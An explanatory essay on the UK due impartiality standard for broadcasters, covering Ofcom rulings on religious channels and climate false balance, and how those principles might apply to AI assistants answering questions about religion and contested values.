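# Due impartiality in broadcasting and what it teaches about how AI assistants speak on religion and contested values

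## What due impartiality means and whom it binds

Due impartiality is the standard that UK law sets for how television and radio treat disputed subjects. It requires broadcasters not to favour one side over another. How strictly this applies depends on the subject and the kind of programme. The communications regulator, Ofcom, sets out the standard in the Ofcom Broadcasting Code (the Code) and decides whether a broadcaster has broken it. Other countries have tried similar rules, including the United States, which dropped its fairness rule in 1987. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer questions about God, scripture and morals one person at a time. The companies that train these assistants largely write their own rules for them.

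A television producer making a programme about whether there is life after death has to decide who appears (a priest, an imam, a humanist, perhaps a doctor who studies near-death experiences), whether the presenter gives a personal opinion, and whether the programme treats the question as open. The producer decides once, before the broadcast, and everybody sees the same programme. The producer also knows the channel and the time slot, and has a fair idea of who will be watching.

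Suppose someone types the same five words into an AI assistant. It could be a student with an essay due, a widow, or a Muslim who wants to know what the Quran teaches. The reply can be a verdict, a summary of what several religions teach, or a question about why the person wants to know. A summary puts the religions in some order, covers them at some length, and either includes or omits the view that death is simply the end. Nobody at the developer sees the question before the answer goes out, so the staff made any decisions about it in general terms, probably months earlier.

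An even earlier choice is whether to mention religion at all. Researchers quoted in OSV News' *AI models overlook religion but also favor some faiths including Catholicism* found that the language models behind assistants were more likely to point to religion for abstract questions about meaning, death or truth, and did so only rarely for practical troubles such as grief, marriage or addiction. So someone who asks about the afterlife in the abstract is more likely to hear about religion than a woman who writes that her husband died in March and she can't sleep, though she may have the same question in mind. The researchers did not call this anti-religious bias, but they did ask whether it was intentional, a question a broadcaster's commissioning editor could normally answer.

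### Impartiality, neutrality, balance, accuracy

People use these four words almost interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion. The Code's rules depend on only two of them. In its rules on impartiality, Ofcom (2019) defines the term as "not favouring one side over another". It doesn't define neutrality or balance there, so for those two the best one can do is make ordinary usage more precise.

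A broadcaster can be impartial without being neutral, which means taking no position. According to Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025), a broadcaster may interpret news events as it sees fit, provided it keeps to the Code, and one accepted way of staying impartial is for presenters to challenge the views they hear. A presenter who presses a bishop on the evidence for the resurrection is hardly neutral, but she is still impartial if she would press a humanist guest just as hard. A report can also be neutral without being impartial, as when it passes on one group's claims without comment or challenge.

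Balance describes how output is divided among views, in minutes, guests or paragraphs. Much of its appeal is that it is easy to measure, but Ofcom states that due impartiality does not require an equal division of time. An assistant can easily fall into this kind of balance by giving each religion one paragraph. In the *AI Christian Benchmark*, a comparison of assistants by the evangelical network the Gospel Coalition, two of the models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both since overtaken), broadly took what it called an "all sides" approach, with different faiths on a roughly equal footing. Whether such a balanced answer is also impartial depends on the question. It may be about right for somebody who asked how religions differ on the afterlife, but it is mostly irrelevant to a Baptist who asked what her own church teaches.

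Ofcom writes that accuracy "entails getting the facts right". On religion, broadcasters need to distinguish what people believe from whether the belief is true. A programme is inaccurate if it presents the immortal soul as a Buddhist doctrine, since most Buddhist schools deny that there is any permanent self, and giving other faiths airtime does not correct the error. But no newsroom can check whether anything of a person survives death. Attribution avoids much of this difficulty. A researcher can verify the statement "Christians believe that the dead will rise", and a sceptic and a believer can both accept it.

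Assistants also lack the broadcaster's means of correcting mistakes publicly. Under the Code, a broadcaster should normally acknowledge and correct a significant mistake in the news on air, and quickly. When an assistant gives a wrong answer about Buddhism, only the person in that conversation receives it. The maker can fix the model but has no later broadcast in which to tell that person about the mistake.

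### What "due" adds

Ofcom defines "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". A broadcaster therefore need not represent every argument, or every facet of every argument. What counts as enough can vary with the subject, the type of programme and channel, the audience's likely expectations, and how far the broadcaster has signalled the content to the audience.

The subject is the easiest of the four to apply to an assistant. A survey of what different faiths teach about heaven needs less care than an item on assisted dying in the week Parliament votes on it, whoever is speaking.

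Programme type is harder to apply to an AI assistant. Ofcom accepts that due impartiality may matter in any genre, including comedy, drama and cinema films shown on television, but it notes that audiences would not normally expect the same approach from a historical drama as from a serious documentary on a live controversy. A broadcaster's schedule separates these genres, while an assistant handles them all in one conversation. A user can ask for a short story in which a dead grandmother comes back to the kitchen, and then, in the next message, ask whether such things happen. The story needs no opposing view, but the question calls for the documentary's approach, and only the user's words mark the change.

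An assistant is better placed than a broadcaster to know what its audience expects. A broadcaster has to guess what a crowd expects, while an assistant answers one person, who has often just explained what she wants. Someone who asks "As a Catholic, how should I think about purgatory?" is requesting an answer from within Catholicism, and a survey of Protestant objections would not provide it. The assistant loses this advantage when the question comes without context. It can then assume nothing about the person, or it can guess her religion from her name, language or country, but that guess might itself amount to favouring a side.

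A television broadcaster can signal its approach simply by announcing at the start that the programme presents one person's view. A business that builds a Bible-study app on top of an AI assistant can signal its approach through the app's name. A general-purpose assistant opens with an empty text box, so it has to signal its approach in the answer itself, for instance by naming the tradition whose teaching it sets out.

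Ofcom's guidance leaves it to broadcasters to decide, as an editorial matter, how to achieve due impartiality. So even where the law binds a broadcaster, it sets the required outcome and leaves most of the method open.

### Whom the rules bind

The legal basis for due impartiality is the *Communications Act 2003*. Section 319 requires Ofcom to set standards for the content of "television and radio services" and lists twelve objectives. Two of these are that news should be duly impartial and that it should be duly accurate. The section also applies the special impartiality requirements of section 320, which extend beyond news to other programmes. They cover political and industrial controversies, along with subjects that relate to current public policy (matters of controversy for short).

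Ofcom turned all this into the thirteen rules of Section Five of the Code. They do not all bind the same services, as Ofcom sets out in its guidance:

| Rules | What they govern | Which services they bind |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 to 5.3 | Accuracy and impartiality in news | All licensed television and radio; the BBC's UK television, radio and on-demand services |
| 5.4 | The service provider's own opinions on matters of controversy | All licensed television; licensed radio except restricted services (small or short-term stations); the same BBC services |
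| 5.5 to 5.12 | Due impartiality on matters of controversy, in any programme | All licensed television; national radio, analogue and digital; the same BBC services |
| 5.13 | Undue prominence for particular people's or bodies' views on those matters | Local and community radio, local digital radio, and radio licensable content services (mostly satellite and cable stations) |

In radio, at least, impartiality duties grow with a station's reach. Outside the news, a local station only has to keep its own opinions out and avoid what Ofcom describes as "a significant imbalance of views" across all its programmes on an issue. A national station has the full set of duties.

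In news, the impartiality rule can apply to any topic, including the afterlife, although Ofcom does not expect an alternative viewpoint in every story. A report on a pope's funeral, for example, need not include an atheist's view. Outside news, Rules 5.5 to 5.12 cover matters of controversy. The afterlife is not usually one, so a documentary about it comes mainly under Section Four, the Code's separate rules for religious programmes. Much of what people ask assistants about religion would also come under Section Four rather than the impartiality rules.

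The BBC's UK public services operate under a Royal Charter and an Agreement with the government rather than Ofcom licences. The Charter and Agreement make BBC programmes subject to the standards in Ofcom's Code. The BBC also has its own editorial guidelines, which extend to its online journalism.

The Act confines Ofcom's code to television and radio, so it generally does not cover newspapers or websites. A newspaper can campaign for or against assisted dying, but a television channel could not, even if it had the same owner and journalists. Among on-demand services, only the BBC's appear in Ofcom's 2025 list. Section Five does not apply to an AI assistant, which has no broadcasting licence and puts out no programmes.

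### Where an assistant's rules come from

What an assistant tells people about religion and contested values depends on decisions at four points, and different people control each one.

The maker first trains a language model on an enormous amount of text until it predicts that text well. At this stage, what the model has learned about a religion such as Sikhism depends on what people happened to write about it and how much of that writing the maker collected. The maker then trains the model further by rewarding some kinds of answer over others, using scores from human raters or other models. Much of the way an assistant discusses religion, including how readily it gives a verdict, probably comes from this second stage.

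The second point is the maker's written rules, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Such a document guides the further training and tells the public what behaviour to expect. Anthropic involved faith leaders in shaping the constitution for its model Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports that executives have been seeking the views of various faith leaders on moral questions. Consultation is better than guesswork, but it brings its own impartiality problem, since somebody at the company has to choose which faiths to invite and who speaks for people who have none.

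Businesses that deploy an assistant in their own products write standing instructions for it, which the user normally does not see. A bank can tell the assistant not to discuss religion, and a Catholic publisher can tell it to answer from the catechism. The user can then ask for a sermon, a rebuttal or a neutral summary. Roughly, a business can adjust the assistant's behaviour within the limits the maker sets, and the user can adjust it within the limits set by both.

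Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each point matters. The Gospel Coalition found wide differences between platforms in how they answered religious questions. Because the technology and the training data are similar across companies, it guessed that the differences came from the makers' alignment teams, the staff who shape a model's conduct. This guess is plausible, but makers do not publish their training data in enough detail to rule out the simpler explanation that the models learned from different text. The group also suggested that DeepSeek R1, its top scorer, might have done well because people had intervened less in its religious answers, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

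The Code makes a broadcast service's provider responsible for due impartiality, and a viewer with a complaint knows which channel she was watching. Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI assistant gives a slanted answer about Islam, because the slant may have come from the training text, the assistant's maker, a hidden instruction from a business, or the way the user put the question.

### How much people ask

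OpenAI reported in autumn 2026 that ChatGPT received about 70 million requests about religion a week, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). From September 2025 to September 2026, about 45% of these requests concerned Islam and 34% Christianity, followed by Hinduism at 4%, Judaism at 2% and Buddhism at 1%. Those shares would amount to a little over 31 million requests a week about Islam and nearly 24 million about Christianity.

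These figures are shares of questions, so they give little direct evidence of who is asking. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some people may be asking about a faith other than their own. Still, OpenAI found that requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and requests about Christianity rose around Easter, which looks more like people practising a religion than studying one.

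The five named religions add up to 86%. The remaining 14% must cover all other religions, and perhaps also questions that concern no particular religion. In *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests* (2026), Tejeda y Moreno, writing for a modern Pagan news site, asked how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about minority practices. The question is fair, because someone, or some program, had to decide whether a message about tarot or the winter solstice is about religion, and that decision can leave a small faith out of the figures.

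People made 22 million requests a week to study religious texts, 16 million to understand practices and holidays, and a similar number about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. The last group, which includes questions like "Is there life after death?", comes to more than two million requests a day. The main requirement for answers about texts and holidays is accuracy, although believers can disagree over a verse as sharply as over any doctrine.

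Section 319 of Britain's *Communications Act 2003* requires Ofcom to consider the likely size and composition of the potential audience, where relevant, when it sets its standards. Ofcom must also consider how likely people are to come across material unintentionally. For AI assistants, the first consideration would favour stricter standards because the audience is vast, while the second would favour looser ones because nearly everyone in that audience asked for the material.

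The Christian Post quotes OpenAI as saying that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth", a role the company leaves to individuals, religious leaders and congregations. This commitment is narrower than due impartiality, because an assistant could decline to judge whether any religion is true and still describe one warmly and another with many caveats.

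## Which subjects call for impartiality

The impartiality rules don't apply to much of the religious talk on British television and radio. A preacher can tell viewers that nobody reaches heaven without Christ, and the channel doesn't have to give Hindus or atheists airtime to reply. But if he argues that Parliament should repeal the abortion law, the channel may well have to present another view. To find out, the broadcaster has to ask whether the programme is news, if not, whether it deals with a matter of controversy, and if so, whether that matter is a major one.

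### News, controversy and major matters

Parliament gave news its own impartiality duty, as the High Court explained in *RT v Ofcom* (2020), where the Russian state broadcaster RT challenged findings against it. Rule 5.1 covers news on any topic, but neither Parliament nor Ofcom has defined news, so Ofcom identifies it largely by a programme's form. A newsreader speaking straight to the audience, a running order of short items and reports from correspondents all suggest news. A long programme built on discussion and interviews suggests current affairs, even on a rolling news channel.

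A two-minute bulletin item about a split in a church is news, but an hour of studio argument about the same split probably isn't. The studio argument has to meet Rules 5.4 to 5.10 only if it deals with a matter of controversy, which can be either a political or industrial dispute or a question of current public policy. Matters of political or industrial controversy are issues that politicians, industry or the media are debating. A matter relates to current public policy if a government, or a body that makes policy on its behalf, is discussing a policy or has already decided on one, even if there is no debate about it.

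The public-policy half could cover almost any subject, since governments have policies on school prayers, burial, animal slaughter and the dates of public holidays. Ofcom narrows it by looking at how the programme treats the subject. A passing, descriptive mention of a policy may not count if the programme offers no opinion on its merits. The same goes for a political conflict in the background of a historical drama, and for personal testimony in a factual programme. Neither strong feelings nor agreement in the audience determines whether a subject is a matter of controversy.

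Rules 5.11 and 5.12 add requirements for major matters. The broadcaster must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give them due weight, either in the same programme or in clearly linked and timely programmes. Major matters are generally of national and often international importance. *Ofcom: RT in breach of due impartiality rules* (Mann, 2022) gives wars as an example. It reports on 29 breaches that Ofcom found in four days of RT's coverage of Ukraine.

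A religious subject can also be a major matter. BizAsiaLive's *Ofcom hands out hefty fine to The Islam Channel* describes a documentary that argued Muslims had historically been deprived of ownership of Jerusalem. Ofcom treated this as a major matter of political controversy, although the city's holiness to Muslims would have been a purely religious subject on its own.

### Why a sermon is usually exempt

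*Communications Act 2003, Section 320* (2003) does not list religion among the matters that call for impartiality. Parliament had already separated religion from political controversy in *Broadcasting Act 1990, Section 6* (1990), which puts the impartiality duty in one paragraph and the duties for religious programmes in another. Under the latter, broadcasters must not exploit viewers' susceptibilities or treat anyone's religious beliefs abusively.

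When Ofcom consulted on its first Code, which took effect in 2005, the Evangelical Alliance asked it to exempt "programmes of religious instruction and teaching" from the rules on major matters and on undue prominence. Ofcom accepted that a Christian channel might report on abortion differently from a mainstream news channel, but it refused the exemption because Section 320 applied to all services and it could not exclude any of them on religious grounds. A sermon is therefore exempt only because of its subject, and it can lose the exemption partway through if the subject changes.

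Three cases show how that happens. On the afternoon of 23 June 2009, the Christian channel Revelation TV showed *The Land Cries Out for the Blood that Was Shed*, a documentary in which every interviewee opposed abortion. The channel told Ofcom that abortion was a moral issue, not a political one, and that all the main parties had members on both sides. This argument has some merit, and Ofcom agreed in its *Broadcast Bulletin, Issue 141* (2009) that a subject that arouses strong opinions does not automatically engage Section Five.

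Ofcom then examined what people in the film had said. They had described defects in the abortion laws of Britain, the United States and Israel, attacked United Nations policy, and talked about their own lobbying. One former lawyer said that legalisation in 1967 had turned abortion "from an individual sin into a national sin". Whether abortion is a sin is a question of doctrine, but he was also judging an Act of Parliament. The film included nobody from the other side, and the channel could not point to linked programmes that did. It had run live phone-ins on the same day, but viewers chose the topics. Ofcom found breaches of Rule 5.5, the basic duty to preserve due impartiality on matters of controversy, and of other rules over graphic images of aborted foetuses.

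The Islam Channel instead argued that it had broadcast facts. In *Ummah Talk*, on 14 October 2009, the presenter and two guests criticised Israel's treatment of Palestinians. They also attacked the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, over his response to the Goldstone Report, a United Nations inquiry into the Gaza conflict of the previous winter. Two days later, *Politics and Beyond* discussed whether countries such as Britain could prosecute Israeli officials for war crimes. The channel said these statements matched international law, the British government's position and the consensus of its viewers, so there was no controversy to balance.

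Ofcom rejected this in 2010, and a review committee reached the same result in Ofcom's *Broadcast Bulletin, Issue 196* (2011). The committee accepted that the channel's largely Muslim audience could influence how it approached impartiality. But it found that Israel's policies did have supporters, and that a viewpoint was still disputed even if most of the channel's viewers, or several international bodies, shared it. The committee found no Israeli government view in either programme, and it decided that the *Ummah Talk* presenter's two mentions of Palestinian rocket attacks were not enough. Both programmes broke Rule 5.5.

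The *Sikh Channel Youth Show* of 26 April 2012 was broadcast live from a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship. Speakers accused the Indian government of genocide against Sikhs and of occupying the Punjab, and some argued for an independent Sikh homeland. One said that Sikhism could not survive in India in its truest form, a claim about both a faith and a state. The channel said it had invited Indian government affiliates and others to take part, but most had not replied or could not come. Ofcom responded in *Broadcast Bulletin, Issue 211* (2012) that invitations alone did not put opposing views on air, and that the presenter could have summarised them. It said it had no remit to judge whether the speakers' political views were valid, and it found a breach of Rule 5.5.

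In all three cases, Ofcom acted because speakers had taken sides on what governments do. The duty applied regardless of the place of broadcast, the audience's faith or the religious language used. But deciding which subjects fall under which rules takes more judgement than the rules suggest. Ofcom investigated the Gaza programmes only under Rule 5.5, although a war would seem clearly to fall under the stricter rules on major matters.

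A programme that doesn't have to include opposing views can still break other rules. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that three other Islam Channel programmes contained material that condoned marital rape and domestic violence, or called women who wore perfume outside the home prostitutes. Ofcom dealt with these under its rule on harm and offence. *Echoes of Truth* (2025), an Ofcom decision about statements on vaccines in a programme on the religious channel Loveworld, also applied a harm rule. Likewise, even if an assistant decides that a question is purely religious, some answers would still be unacceptable. A wife who asks whether her faith obliges her to submit to violence needs protection far more than a range of views.

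### The BBC's wider category

Ofcom's first Code left the BBC's impartiality to the BBC's own governors. Ofcom later amended Section Five to cover BBC services, as set out in its *Due impartiality and elections statement*. The film magazine *Documentary* describes impartiality at the BBC as both a regulatory requirement and "an elevated self-standard".

The BBC's own standard covers more subjects. According to the trade magazine Broadcast, the 2019 guidelines largely tied impartiality to politics and public policy, while the version in force since September 2025 applies to "controversial issues" more broadly. These include subjects of high public and political debate or sensitivity, and matters of substantive debate or importance in a particular area or community.

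The BBC's category includes disputes that may have nothing to do with any government. Whether a gurdwara should admit mixed-faith weddings, or whether a synagogue should let women lead prayers, can divide a community for years without any politician commenting. A documentary that took one side would probably not need to include a reply from the other under the Code, but it might under the BBC's guidelines. The BBC's category is arguably a better fit for an assistant, because many of the people asking about such a dispute belong to the community that is having it. But it is also vaguer, and applying it still requires knowing that the dispute exists.

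### When a question is settled

Broadcasters may not need to include an opposing view, even on a subject of fierce public argument, if the underlying question is settled. To judge whether it is, Ofcom suggests that they look for independent reports, such as those commissioned by Parliament. They should also consider whether science has established the point, and whether established political parties or significant scientific institutions appear to challenge it. Ofcom gives the scientific principles behind human-caused global warming as an example of a settled question.

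An opinion does not become settled by being popular. The Court of Appeal considered a related point in RT's appeal. According to the law firm Wiggin, Sir Geoffrey Vos held that a dominant media narrative opposed to RT's views did not by itself override the special impartiality requirements. A broadcaster therefore can't leave out one side because viewers have heard the other side everywhere else or because nearly everyone agrees with it.

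Ofcom's factors suit questions of fact. No scientific institution can establish the answer to a moral question, so whether it counts as "settled" depends mostly on politics, and the word comes close to meaning that no significant party is still arguing. Such agreement does little to guarantee that the answer is right. It also gives politicians some power to reopen a question by disputing it, even where the evidence has not changed. A settled policy also remains current public policy, and Ofcom states explicitly in its guidance that a matter can call for impartiality even if Parliament has a settled policy on it.

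Parliament once made a different exception, based on values. Under the 1990 Act, the television regulator of the time had to make clear in its code that due impartiality did not require neutrality about everything or "detachment from fundamental democratic principles". The Act did not list those principles. That wording is still a useful statement of the idea, but Section 320 of the 2003 Act does not repeat it.

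In July 2019, a *BBC Breakfast* presenter commented on Donald Trump's tweets telling four congresswomen to "go back" to other countries. The BBC's complaints unit partly upheld a complaint that the programme had broken the BBC's impartiality requirements. Ofcom's *Broadcast and On Demand Bulletin, Issue 388* (2019) records that the Director-General overturned the finding after public criticism. Those involved disagreed about whether a presenter could call a particular politician racist, or imply it, though hardly any of them thought the BBC should be neutral about racism itself.

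Four religious subjects show how far each exception reaches.

Evolution is the easiest case. The science is established and no major British party contests it, so a natural history programme does not need to include a creationist. A preacher can still teach that God made the world in six days. If he campaigns for state schools to teach this in science lessons, he has entered a debate about public policy. The broadcaster then owes viewers a fair account of that debate, but it need not pretend that the biology is in doubt.

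**Same-sex marriage** is harder to classify. Parliament legalised it for England and Wales in 2013 and the main parties have largely stopped arguing about it, so it looks settled as a political controversy, but it is still current public policy. The democratic-principles exception doesn't clearly apply. Equality before the law is surely such a principle, but Britain counted as a democracy long before it allowed same-sex couples to marry. Whether a church should marry them is a separate question, on which churches disagree and which science cannot answer.

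The values exception matters more for blasphemy. England and Wales abolished the offence in 2008, and freedom of expression is among the most fundamental democratic principles. A presenter need not be neutral about killing a cartoonist. But whether public-order law should punish someone for burning a Quran is a live policy question, and a programme about it would be wrong to use free speech as a reason to leave out one side.

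**Caste** splits in a similar way. A broadcaster can treat it as settled that nobody is born untouchable in any sense that should limit their rights, but whether British equality law should name caste explicitly calls for impartiality. Parliament told ministers to add it in 2013, but in 2018 the government decided to rely on the courts instead, and Dalit and Hindu organisations took different sides. All four subjects are too broad to test as a whole, so a broadcaster has to separate what is true, what a faith teaches and what the law should be.

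### Six questions for an assistant

Suppose an assistant's maker adopted the Code's test voluntarily. For a user in Britain, six ordinary questions might come out like this:

| Question | Category under the test | What the answer would need |
|---|---|---|
| What did the Pope say about the war this week? | News | An accurate report, with a response from anyone he criticised where appropriate |
| Do I have to be baptised to be saved? | Neither news nor a matter of controversy | No opposing view |
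| Is abortion murder? | Doctrine or ethics, or a matter of controversy if the person means the law | It depends on the meaning |
| Should doctors be allowed to help dying patients end their lives? | Major matter | A wide range of significant views, with due weight |
| Did humans evolve from other animals? | Settled matter | The scientific answer |
| Should two men be able to marry? | Current public policy, with little remaining party dispute | Some account of other views, probably brief |

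The test works fairly well for baptism, assisted dying and evolution. It is harder to apply to the question about the Pope, because Ofcom recognises news by its newsreaders and running orders, and an assistant has neither. An assistant may report this morning's events in the middle of a conversation about prayer. The assistant's maker would have to define news by content instead, perhaps as any statement about recent events, which would cover far more than Ofcom's category does.

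An AI assistant has no editor to review how it classifies a question. Revelation TV's staff could watch the finished film before broadcast, and Ofcom could examine all of it afterwards. An assistant asked "Is abortion murder?" has only those three words and must classify them while it writes the reply. If it assumes the question is about the law, a Catholic teenager who wanted to know what her church teaches gets a political debate. If it assumes the question is about doctrine, a voter gets only one church's case. Asking which they meant is sensible but tiresome if the assistant does it every time. Even then, the next message may change the category, since "so should it be illegal?" is a natural follow-up.

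Ofcom's handling of the Revelation film suggests that it is better to sort statements than topics. An assistant could explain Catholic teaching on abortion without a rebuttal, and bring in other views when the conversation turns to what the law should be. This would still require judgment, as the remark about a "national sin" shows, but each judgment would be narrower.

### One assistant, many countries

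The Code applies to international matters as well as British ones, and Ofcom expects impartiality in coverage of an American presidential election. Ofcom accepts that less impartiality may be due on a foreign subject, or on a service that broadcasts outside the United Kingdom. It made no such allowance in the Islam Channel case, because it considered the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to be of national concern in Britain. A general-purpose assistant has no home country, so it cannot adjust its impartiality according to whether a subject is foreign or domestic.

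Whether same-sex marriage is an open question depends on the country. In India, the Supreme Court declined to recognise it in 2023 and left the matter to Parliament, so the question is open. In Uganda, a law passed the same year made same-sex acts punishable by life imprisonment. Blasphemy is no longer an offence in England, but it can carry the death penalty in Pakistan. India's constitution abolished untouchability, but caste quotas for jobs and university places are a regular election issue there, so a question about caste that seems historical to someone in Leeds may concern an upcoming vote for someone in Patna.

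The public-policy half of the test broadens most when applied globally. A policy counts once a government has decided on it, even if nobody in that country disputes it. If a decision by any government is enough, almost any doctrine could qualify. In Britain, whether a Muslim may leave Islam is a question for scholars and families, but in several countries it is a matter of criminal law. An assistant that applied the test globally would have to include opposing views when answering many plain questions about belief.

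A maker could instead use the standards of the user's own country. Location is easy to estimate, but it is a poor guide to what a migrant or traveller wants to know. A larger problem is that a government can remove an opinion from public debate by imprisoning people who hold it. The question would then look settled if the test were whether established parties still argue about it, and the assistant would say least about it in the countries where dissenters most need it to speak.

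Applying one standard everywhere avoids that, but the maker then has to choose whose standard to use. It can answer much of what people ask by naming the country and reporting its law as a fact. But it can't avoid taking a position on whether the law is just, or on whether that question is open at all. A British broadcaster that declines to be neutral between free speech and the execution of blasphemers can point to principles its own country broadly shares. A company that does the same in Pakistan is equally justified, in the view of anyone who accepts those principles, but has no national consensus behind it.

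## How much weight each view is due, and how false balance arises

When a subject calls for impartiality, a broadcaster still has to decide how much room to give each view. Rule 5.7 of the Code forbids broadcasters to misrepresent views or facts, and requires them to present views "with due weight over appropriate timeframes". Rule 5.12 also requires due weight on major matters. Neither rule gives a number. Ofcom explains "due weight" by referring broadcasters to its definition of "due", so due weight is whatever weight suits the subject and the programme. That definition is nearly circular, and the guidance is more useful for what it excludes.

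A broadcaster doesn't have to match each argument with its direct opposite. If a hospice doctor speaks against assisted dying, the programme need not find a hospice doctor who supports it. Ofcom also says it will "not always be necessary" to present an opposing view that contradicts established fact or the "established view of the majority". The first ground depends on evidence and the second on how many people hold a view. On climate science, both lead to the same decision. On religion they may not, since in a country where most people believe in God, the second ground alone would let a broadcaster leave atheists out. Ofcom reduces this risk by warning that popular agreement doesn't settle a controversy. A company that borrowed Ofcom's sentence for its AI assistant's rules would do better to drop the part about majorities.

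Weight also depends on how a programme treats a view. On major matters, broadcasters may debate a view they disagree with, but they must not "dismiss or denigrate" it or include it simply as a way to put forward their own. If a presenter is sarcastic throughout a Hindu guest's four-minute interview, the guest's view gets very little weight despite the airtime. An assistant can produce the same effect with caveats, for example by explaining the Christian resurrection in Christian terms, then explaining reincarnation and adding that there is no scientific evidence for it. Science hasn't confirmed either one, so the caveat gives them unequal weight even if the explanations are the same length.

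### False balance on the air

The philosophy paper *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* describes false balance as presenting two sides as if they had "comparable epistemic standing", roughly an equal claim to be believed. The fullest account of how this happens at a broadcaster is the BBC Trust's *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC's coverage of science* (2011). The Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, commissioned it from the geneticist Steve Jones. Researchers at Imperial College London also analysed several weeks of output from the summers of 2009 and 2010 and found no significant factual errors. Jones thought the coverage was generally very good. His main complaint was that the BBC applied its impartiality guidelines too rigidly and so gave too much attention to marginal opinion.

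One of his examples was an item on genetically modified potatoes on *Today*, Radio 4's morning news programme, in June 2010. A correspondent interviewed a scientist at an experimental plot near Norwich. A Friends of the Earth campaigner then spoke in the studio for longer than either of them, and neither was there to answer her. She said the crop would contaminate other potato varieties, and the programme did not correct her, though almost all commercial potatoes grow from tubers, not seed.

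Jones wanted the BBC to keep including opponents. Some scientists worry about genes crossing between species, and economists disagree about how modified crops affect peasant farmers, so the programme could have found critics who knew the subject. The producers apparently settled for the first opponent they found. Much false balance probably starts this way, when broadcasters rightly decide to include criticism but choose the critic poorly.

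The callers made a February 2010 phone-in on herbal medicine one-sided. The scientist whom the producers had invited couldn't come, so the only expert on air was the chair of a herbal practitioners' association. Only about three of the live comments were critical. People who believe a herb cured them are more likely to ring a radio station than people who never tried it. The text used to train a language model has a similar weakness, because enthusiasts and opponents write a great deal about a subject while indifferent people write almost nothing.

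On climate change, Jones cited a 2008 survey in which 97% of specialists in atmospheric physics considered human activity a significant cause of warming. In a 2010 poll, fewer than half of the British public thought scientists agreed about this. He suggested the gap might reflect a failure by the media. It might, but people learn about climate change from many sources, and the two polls can't show how much of the gap came from broadcasting.

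The Trust accepted that programmes should not give "equal weight to opinion and to evidence". Three years later, Jones said that BBC News was still making the same mistakes, according to Ponsford (2014) in *'BBC News sticking two fingers up to management'*.

By then *Today* had broadcast another example, a February 2014 discussion between Lord Lawson, a former Chancellor who chaired the sceptical Global Warming Policy Foundation, and the climate scientist Sir Brian Hoskins. The BBC later found that the item had given their views on climate science equal standing. When *Today* invited Lawson back on 10 August 2017, the day of the London premiere of Al Gore's second climate film, the producers tried to avoid a repeat by not pairing him with a scientist and by asking him to discuss the economics of renewable energy.

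Lawson talked about the science anyway. He said that all the experts denied any increase in extreme weather, and that average world temperature had fallen slightly over the past ten years. Both statements were wrong. The presenter had put Gore's case on extreme weather to him, but when Lawson made the temperature claim, the presenter called it "an argument on both sides" and returned to solar power.

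Ofcom (2018) found that the interview broke Rule 5.1. BBC News' *BBC climate change interview breached broadcasting standards* reported that this was the first breach Ofcom had found against the BBC since it took over regulating the corporation in 2017. The BBC had failed on accuracy because it broadcast Lawson's false statements without adequate challenge and did not tell listeners in the introduction that his view of the science went against the weight of scientific opinion. Ofcom did not object to his being a guest, which it treated as the broadcaster's choice. It also cleared what he had said about energy costs and subsidies, partly because the BBC's environment analyst had concluded that Gore was right about the world and Lawson was right about the United Kingdom. Lawson was therefore due a full hearing on energy costs and subsidies but a firm correction on climate science, even though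 he discussed them only a few sentences apart.

Lawson had also appeared in *The Great Global Warming Swindle*, a film by Martin Durkin that Channel 4 showed in March 2007. It argued that human activity was not the main cause of global warming. Ofcom received 265 complaints from the public, plus a 176-page complaint from a group that included scientists. Ofcom (2008) decided that the first four of the film's five parts did not have to be impartial, because they dealt with the causes of climate change, which it treated as settled. Only the fifth part broke Rules 5.11 and 5.12. It attacked climate policies for harming poor countries and included nobody who defended them.

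Oddly, once a matter is settled, a denier's film can leave out the climatologists, just as a programme about the climate can leave out the deniers. The remaining safeguard was Rule 2.2, under which factual programmes must not materially mislead the audience, but Ofcom enforces it only where the misleading material is likely to cause harm or offence. The film had shown a temperature graph whose time axis ran to 2000 although the data stopped around 1990. Channel 4 fixed the graph for the repeat, and Ofcom found no breach, reasoning that viewers already knew the mainstream theory and could see that the film was a polemic.

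In Ofcom Swindle Complaint's *Press and Blog Coverage*, the complainants objected that Ofcom had called the science controversial on some pages and settled on another. Their objection had merit, because Ofcom declined to judge the film's accuracy on the grounds that those involved in the debate disagreed about the facts, yet lifted the impartiality duty because of a broad consensus. Ofcom's best defence is that it meant a political consensus, which can exist while some scientists still disagree.

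Outside the news, the Code imposes no general duty of accuracy, so an AI developer that copied only the impartiality rules would leave the same gap. The developer also couldn't rely on Ofcom's point about viewers, because a user may be fourteen and may never have heard the mainstream view.

### What false balance does to an audience

Several experiments have tested whether giving both sides misleads people. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read one of four kinds of news article: one with claims for and against a link between vaccines and autism, one with only the claims against, one with only the claims for, and one on an unrelated topic. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to believe, wrongly, that experts were divided.

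A journalist might reply that reports can avoid false balance by saying how many experts are on each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this remedy under favourable conditions. Participants estimated the overall review score of ten unnamed films, five that critics had mostly praised and five that had divided them. Everyone saw a table with the exact number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. The excerpts should have made little difference, because the table already counted the reviews they came from.

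Koehler ran this experiment three times, with 195, 300 and 301 participants before exclusions. Each time, people who had read the two opposing excerpts separated the good films from the mediocre ones less sharply than people who had seen only the table. The two groups' averages differed by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest difference came from the version in which participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it.

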